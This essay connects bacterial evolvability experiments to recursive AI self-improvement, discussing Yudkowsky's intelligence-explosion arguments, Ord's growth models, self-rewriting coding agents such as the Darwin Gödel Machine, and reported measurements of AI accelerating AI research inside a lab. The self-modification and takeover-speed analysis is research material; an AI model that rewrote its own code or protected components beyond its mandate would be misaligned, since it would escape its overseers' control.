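A commenter raised DNA error correction as an objection to "The Lens That Sees Its Flaws", but the example bears more directly on Yudkowsky's posts about evolution. Mutation is part of the meta level, and proofreading by enzymes changes how often it happens. Bacteria offer a better test of this than fossils, because researchers can follow them for thousands of generations and measure their mutation rates. If DNA counts as an exception partly because it made copying more accurate, proofreading should count too. It also meets Yudkowsky's condition, since the carriers' offspring immediately have fewer harmful mutations. But the enzymes compare a new strand only with the old one, so they correct copying errors while preserving harmful genes as faithfully as useful ones, and they cannot correct errors in what selection has favored.

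Selection sometimes favors less accurate copying of DNA. In an experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988, several of the 12 populations of *E. coli* lost part of their DNA repair and became mutators, which mutate at a much higher rate. Most of the extra mutations are useless or harmful, but a few help. Bacteria reproduce by dividing, so a broken repair gene stays in the same cell as any helpful mutation it has caused, and the two spread together. In a sexual species, recombination would soon separate them.

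*Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population* (Woods, Barrick and colleagues, 2011) reports another result from this experiment that is relevant to the limit of two generations. The researchers revived bacteria frozen at generation 500. Those whose descendants would eventually take over were 6.3% less fit than rivals whose descendants would die out. Had that gap stayed constant, they would have gone extinct within about 350 more generations. The researchers then restarted evolution from two clones of each kind, ten times per clone. After 883 generations, the descendants of the eventual winners were on average about 2.1% fitter than those of the eventual losers.

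The winners' rivals had a mutation that helped at first but seems to have removed most of the benefit of later changes to a gene called *spoT*. Such changes appeared in 6 of 20 replays from the winners and in none of 20 from the rivals, although the winners had no higher mutation rate. A lineage can therefore survive at a disadvantage for hundreds of generations and then win because it has more room to improve, so Yudkowsky's figure of two generations is too strict. His reasoning about immediate benefits is better supported, because the winners' early mutations had already made them fitter than their ancestor, and their greater potential to improve was a side effect.

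None of this shows that selection built a mechanism for producing useful variation. Biologists use the term evolvability for the capacity to produce useful variation that offspring can inherit. Wagner (2022) wrote that there was still little experimental evidence that evolvability had evolved because selection favored it.

*Experimental evolution of evolvability* (Barnett, Meister and Rainey, 2025) reports an experiment on the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. In still tubes, the bacterium can switch by mutation between two types, one that makes cellulose and forms a mat on the surface and one that makes no cellulose. The experimenters started each tube from a single colony and gave it three or six days, depending on the direction of the switch, to produce a mutant of the opposite type. One mutant colony then started the next tube, which had to switch back. If a lineage failed, it went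 extinct and a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage replaced it. The experiment had four groups of eight lineages.

One group died out. In two others, the surviving lineages had lost part of their DNA repair, which raised their mutation rates 300-fold and 350-fold. The remaining group lasted for 80 switches, and in it a lineage evolved a single gene that mutated very easily while the rest of its genome stayed stable. The gene contained a seven-letter sequence, GGTGCCC, that the cell sometimes duplicated or dropped when its copying machinery slipped. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so the seven extra letters garbled the rest of the gene and disabled it. This turned cellulose production on, and dropping the extra copy turned production off again.

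Each further copy of the sequence made slipping more likely. With five extra copies, the gene mutated this way more than 10,000 times as often as it had in the ancestor. As lineages came to rely on the sequence, extinctions fell from 26% to 10% per switch. Other mutations accompanied 21% of switches to the cellulose-free type made by slipping, compared with 6% of those made by other routes. Some of these mutations raised fitness, so the benefit went beyond switching between the two types.

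Yudkowsky's condition holds here too. Before the sequence first duplicated, other mutations had raised the gene's activity 30-fold, which made slipping more likely. These mutations spread because each one produced the type that the cells needed at the time. Selection among lineages then preserved those whose past mutations happened to make the next switch easier. This second kind of selection contributed a great deal, and without replacements for extinct lineages, all four groups would have died out early.

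Barnett and colleagues call their setup contrived and think such strict conditions are probably uncommon in nature. But they expect something similar in disease-causing bacteria, because these face repeated immune attacks and often carry unstable genes of this kind. Evolvability can also increase in simulations. According to ScienceAlert's *New evidence reveals evolution itself may actually be evolving*, Kumawat and colleagues (2025) found about a thousandfold increase in mutations among digital organisms that kept moving between familiar and new environments.

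### Does selection correct its own errors?

The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, where Barnett, Meister and Rainey work, announced that their results "challenge the long-held view that evolution operates without foresight", but their paper describes natural selection as a blind process. In a statement in Scimex's *How evolution can improve the ability to evolve* (2025), one of the researchers referred only to mechanisms that "seem to confer evolutionary foresight". This more cautious wording fits the experiment, because the bacteria prepared for a change that their ancestors had already experienced dozens of times.

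But a process can learn from the past without foresight. In *How Can Evolution Learn?*, Watson and Szathmáry (2016) draw on formal links between evolution and learning theory, which explains how small adjustments can store experience and guide later behavior. On this view, evolution learns when past selection changes which variations are likely to appear next. The unstable gene in *Pseudomonas* is an example. Yudkowsky's picture of an interpreter that its programs almost never alter is therefore too rigid, at least for bacteria, where the products of selection can change the supply of mutations within a few years.

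Second-order correction, in which knowledge of how a process errs changes its result, is much harder to find. The unstable gene reflects the environment's alternation between the two conditions, but it contains no information about how selection tends to go wrong. If the conditions stopped alternating, the gene would keep mutating until more stable versions replaced it. In this respect the lineage resembles a rat whose sense of time has recalibrated, rather than the forecaster, who can read her record and apply it to a new kind of event before it happens.

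In a second experiment by Barnett and colleagues, selection removed a harmful change only after most lineages had made it. The experiment started 32 lineages from a strain with one extra copy of the seven-letter sequence and required a switch every 24 hours. Most lineages made the first switch by dropping the extra copy, which worked just as well that day as adding three more. But this left them with a gene that rarely slipped, and every lineage that had dropped the copy died at the next switch. Those that had added copies survived, and the final lineages had an average of eight extra copies.

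The researchers ran this second experiment because lineages in the first that gained many copies of the sequence kept falling back to one. They reasoned that the tubes held so many bacteria for so long that a suitable mutant would usually appear without an extreme mutation rate. So they cut the population to a thirtieth of its size and shortened the time allowed, and longer repeats evolved within ten switches.

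## From examining oneself to rewriting oneself

Barnett and colleagues could redesign their experiment but not their own brains. Yudkowsky was interested in a mind that could redesign both its experiments and itself.

He explains this in *My Kind of Reflection*, a 2008 follow-up to his essay on circular justification. He writes that all his philosophy on the subject comes from trying to work out how to build an AI that applies its own principles of reasoning to itself while rewriting its source code. When he discusses using induction to justify induction, he is picturing an AI considering whether to change the part of itself that performs induction. Nobody would want it to delete that part just because a philosopher had called induction unjustifiable.

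Yudkowsky expects people who inspect their foundations to also improve them. His example is Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. To an untrained person, Thor seems a simpler explanation of lightning than Maxwell's equations. Scientists concluded that the equations are simpler in the sense that matters, because they take less information to specify. They learned to judge simplicity mathematically, although a thunder god is still easier for them to picture.

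An AI with the forecaster's bias could go further by finding and rewriting the code that lowers the probability of unwelcome events. Its first answer would then be 30% and would need no correction. A bad edit would also do more damage than the forecaster's overcorrection, which spoils only one forecast. It would affect all the AI's later judgments, including those about what to edit next. Yudkowsky admits in the same post that he has not yet formalized the difference between this kind of reflection and circular logic.

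### Folding the levels together

Yudkowsky described what such an AI might do in "Recursive Self-Improvement", a post of 1 December 2008 that became a chapter of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He predicted that at some point an AI would become far more capable than anything else around, and that this would take weeks or hours rather than years or decades.

He divides the causes of any achievement into five levels. Building a bridge is on the object level. The builders rely on knowledge, such as how gravity works, and they have that knowledge thanks to metaknowledge, meaning discoveries about how to discover things, such as science. Both depend on the cognitive level, which in people is the brain's circuitry. At the top is what he calls the metacognitive level, the process that built the circuitry. For people this is natural selection, and for an AI it is at first the programmers.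 (This is not the metacognition that psychologists study.)

Suppose someone asks an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This is an object-level problem, like designing a bridge. But if the AI's own memory uses the old algorithm, the AI can install the new one in itself and start its next problem with a better memory. Its object level and its metacognitive level have become the same thing. Yudkowsky thinks people have never done this, because "inventing science is not rewriting your neural circuitry".

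One commenter, a professional programmer, asked what "better" would mean for a memory algorithm. A new version might store more but retrieve it more slowly, and he would expect little improvement in many standard algorithms. Yudkowsky replied that a sophisticated AI would know which of its other tasks depended on memory, and how much. He conceded that an AI without that understanding would have more trouble rewriting itself, and that human programmers would probably do most of the work.

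To show why a loop of this kind matters, Yudkowsky compares two investors. One spends the $10 a year that her bond pays, so her total income after *t* years is *y* = 10*t*. The other uses each payment to buy more bonds, so her yearly income depends on how much she has already earned. In general, he says, recursion replaces *y* = *f*(*t*), where progress depends on time, with d*y*/d*t* = *f*(*y*), where the rate of progress depends on the progress so far. He doubts that anyone could describe a real self-improving AI by solving such equations. He uses them to explain why he does not expect past trends to continue, because the future will contain a feedback loop that the past did not.

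### Flatline or blow up

Yudkowsky then argues that an AI improving itself "should either flatline or blow up". A compiler, which translates programs into machine code, flatlines: it can optimize its own code and run perhaps 50% faster, but repeating the process brings no further gain. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, also flatlined. It improved some of its own rules for finding rules, then ran out of improvements. A more capable AI would find improvements that led to others, and its progress would explode. Steady progress would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns.

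The equations don't support this. Suppose d*y*/d*t* = *y*^*p*, starting from *y* = 1, where a larger *p* means that progress does more to speed up further progress. At *t* = 0.9, *y* is about 2.1 if *p* = 0.5, about 2.5 if *p* = 1, and 10 if *p* = 2. With *p* = 2, *y* becomes infinite at *t* = 1. With *p* = 0.5, it reaches 4 at *t* = 2 and 36 at *t* = 10, and it keeps growing without leveling off or becoming infinite at any finite time. Every *p* between 0 and 1 gives this kind of growth, so steady growth does not need an exact value of *p*.

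Yudkowsky's claim makes more sense as one about human timescales. Take *p* = 0.5 again. If one unit of *t* is a century, the AI needs about 83 years to double its ability, and people would say it had flatlined. If one unit is a minute, its ability grows about 500,000-fold in a day, and people would say it had exploded. A machine working alone need not improve at a pace that people find convenient. But this argument gives no reason to rule out such a pace, and it is weaker when people do part of the work, because their speed then helps set the pace.

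Another commenter called the claim the most important and controversial one in the post. He argued that it was convincing only if nothing slowed the process, and that continued study of the same subject yields less and less. Yudkowsky asked what could plausibly slow it, other than a law of diminishing returns, which he thought history had nearly ruled out. He suggested that bureaucracy slows human economies, but only because people are foolish and have conflicting interests, and that an AI would have neither problem. His answer therefore depends heavily on what history shows about diminishing returns.

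### What the hominids show

Yudkowsky is referring to the history of the human brain. Natural selection worked on it with roughly constant force and no insight. If better brains had become steadily harder to find, each advance should have taken much longer than the last. Yet it did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. Human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and they don't need a thousand times as many genes as a chimpanzee's. He concludes that the search for better brains did not meet diminishing returns, at least up to the human level.

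One commenter replied that conditions may have happened to favor intelligence in one lineage for a while. People can study this history only because some lineage became intelligent enough, so they would see a successful one no matter how rare such success was. Yudkowsky had reasoned similarly about nuclear war, pointing out that optimists also live in the worlds where war comes. The selection is stronger here, because nobody studies the history of brains in worlds where brains stayed small. Another commenter answered that this effect should have sped up all of evolution, not just the last stretch. Yudkowsky did not address the point in his long reply to the comments, but he gave it a section in a technical report five years later.

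Even if the hominid record is representative, it shows how hard it is for natural selection to find better brains, and engineers may find different things hard. Yudkowsky acknowledges this gap in the argument. An AI that understands its own design might use up the good ideas quickly, while natural selection keeps finding new ones by chance.

There is also no agreed scale for measuring returns. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of chess programs, whose progress looks roughly linear in Elo ratings, the standard measure of strength. But Elo is a logarithm of the odds of winning, so the same progress looks exponential in the odds. Yudkowsky measures brains partly by what they can build, which makes the last step to humans look enormous, although it looks modest when measured by brain volume.

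Several readers thought that recursion was nothing new. One pointed out that ancestral humans chose their mates partly for their intelligence, so brains had helped shape later brains. Yudkowsky replied by imagining a cavewoman who falls in love with a man because his slightly mutated visual cortex, useless in itself, will make better mutations possible later. No one chooses a partner that way, so although sexual selection changes which traits spread, it does not give evolution foresight.

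The same reader argued that engineers already use computers to design faster computers. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky proposed a thought experiment to gauge the strength of this loop. He asked how much more slowly the next generation of chips would arrive if Intel's engineers could use only computers from 1998. He also asked how much faster it would arrive if they had computers from 2018, sealed so that they could not copy the design. He did not know the answers, but they would show whether the loop speeds up chip development enough to matter.

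Hanson gave an example of a weak loop. In the 1960s, the engineer Douglas Engelbart led a team that built computer tools to help it build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing. By Hanson's account, the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools, and the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. He thought useful tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community. In 2010 he argued that minds are like cities in this respect, because both have too many interdependent parts for anyone to redesign them all at once.

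### How long each round takes

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats the size of the returns on self-improvement as an open problem. He compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron leads to an average of *k* new ones. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. He calls the AI equivalent an "intelligence fizzle". For example, an AI that invests 1,000 units of work might gain only the logarithm of 1,000, about 6.908. Reinvesting that raises the gain to about 6.915, and further reinvestment adds almost nothing. If *k* is far above 1, the result is an intelligence explosion.

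He places an "intelligence combustion" between the two, with *k* slightly above 1, in which AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy. This is roughly the steady middle course he thought almost impossible in 2008. He attributes the view to Hanson and still argues for the explosion, but he now wants each side to state its assumptions precisely enough that historical evidence could contradict them.

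The first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The doubling was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. Yudkowsky writes that if the prompt neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a chain reaction depends on both how long each round takes and how much it adds.

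Ord's analysis centers on the length of a round, which he calls the generation time. In the equation with *p* = 2, growth becomes infinite because progress feeds back continuously. Real AI systems improve in steps, as one model helps to build the next. If each step adds the square of the current level, an AI that starts at 1 goes to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. That is extremely fast, but the level is finite after any number of steps. It can become infinite within a fixed time only if the steps shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit.

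Ord illustrates this with Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model. AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next takes six months, and all the doublings fit into four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, because people have to build factories and run experiments, the process stops speeding up after three years and nine months, and computers get 16 times faster every year after that. Ord expects generation times to have a lower limit of this kind, and growth to slow down later as AI runs out of improvements.

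This makes infinite growth less likely, but it is not very reassuring. Ord points out that even if AI made research only ten times faster, society would have to cope with a decade of progress every year.

Ord also expects the quickest loops of self-improvement to stop producing improvements first. An AI agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the surrounding code that gives it tools and instructions. An agent can rewrite its scaffold in seconds, but he thinks this would bring limited gains unless something also improved the model.

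### Agents that rewrite their own code

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an agent that rewrites its own scaffold. The name comes partly from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice, so they tested each change instead. When a commenter raised Schmidhuber's idea in 2008, Yudkowsky agreed that it described genuine recursion but thought it would be harder to achieve than Schmidhuber believed.

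They began with a simple coding agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picked an agent from an archive, favoring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent studied records of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The system then tested the new version and added it to the archive if it could still edit code. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, compared with 20% for the original. On a second test, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included better editing tools and a step in which the agent reviewed its own work.

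Zhang and colleagues ran a version of Yudkowsky's Intel test. They had the original agent make all the changes, so no improved agent worked on its successors. The system did worse, which shows that the agents' improvements helped them make further improvements. The system also did worse without the archive, when each agent built on the one just before it, because some weak agents had useful descendants.

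The agents could rewrite their tools, instructions and way of working, including how they edited themselves. They could not change the underlying language model, the tests, or the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. In Yudkowsky's 2008 terms, this is closer to inventing science than to rewriting the brain, and part of the meta level remained protected.

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, adds that Gödel Agent changes its code while it is running, which is what Yudkowsky had in mind when he wrote of an AI "directly rewriting your own source code in RAM". The survey also describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges each agent by its clade, meaning the agent together with its descendants.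 The *E. coli* that eventually won in Lenski's experiment were at first less fit than the rivals they replaced, which shows why it is useful to count descendants. Being able to edit the modification procedure still does not let an agent change its language model, a step that Zhang and colleagues left for future work because training a model takes so much computing power.

### The loop inside an AI company

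AI companies now use their current models to do much of the work of training new ones. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, proposes ways to track how far AI is building its own next version. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that the company estimated its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development.

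IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) says that Claude led an estimated 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work but did none of it entirely on its own. To make the estimate, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and grouped them into categories. Claude then investigated how much AI contributed to each, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the ratings. Models can be biased for or against their own work, so the rise is more informative than the exact figure.

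Even if AI does a large share of the work, progress isn't necessarily much faster, because the remaining human work may hold everything up. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the speed of progress directly. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and in November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

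These numbers allow a rough answer to the Intel question. If the old pace was 1 and the new one is 2, AI contributes about 0.8 of the increase, so without it Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old pace, or 40% more slowly than now. The calculation is crude, since AI already helped a little in the earlier period, but it describes a much stronger loop than Engelbart's.

The evidence has gaps. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell to 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and the results may not carry over to messier work. He also reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the speed-up. Readers cannot check all of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative,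 saying it could help competitors.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold of progress at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it. Earlier that week, Anthropic had written in a securities filing only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

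Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period. But Ord's analysis shows that a doubled pace could be either the start of an explosion or a move to a faster but steady rate, depending on how much shorter each round can become.

So far the loop has neither flatlined nor blown up. This does not refute Yudkowsky's prediction, which was about an AI that improves itself without human help. But he expected no benefit from recursion before that stage. In his account, programmers use their own intelligence to improve the young AI, "not getting any benefit of recursion in doing so", until it can take over the work of improving itself. People at Anthropic are already getting a large benefit from recursion while they still supervise the work.

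Today's AI also improves itself with less understanding than he imagined. In 2008 he told a commenter that, unlike evolution, an AI with insight into its own algorithms would not make changes by random testing. Claude can read and reason about the code that trains its successor, but that code produces a network of billions of numbers that nobody fully understands, so Anthropic has to train and test the network to learn whether an idea worked. Zhang and colleagues compare their trials to natural selection for the same reason, although the changes their agents propose, unlike mutations, are ones the agents have grounds to think will help.

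The main obstacle to progress within weeks or hours is the time that training and testing take. An agent can change its scaffold in seconds, but Ord estimates that each cycle of designing better pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, takes months. AI that did all the human work could shorten that cycle, but the experiments would still have to be run. A model that found ways to adjust its own network directly, without training a successor from scratch, would come much closer to the program Yudkowsky described.
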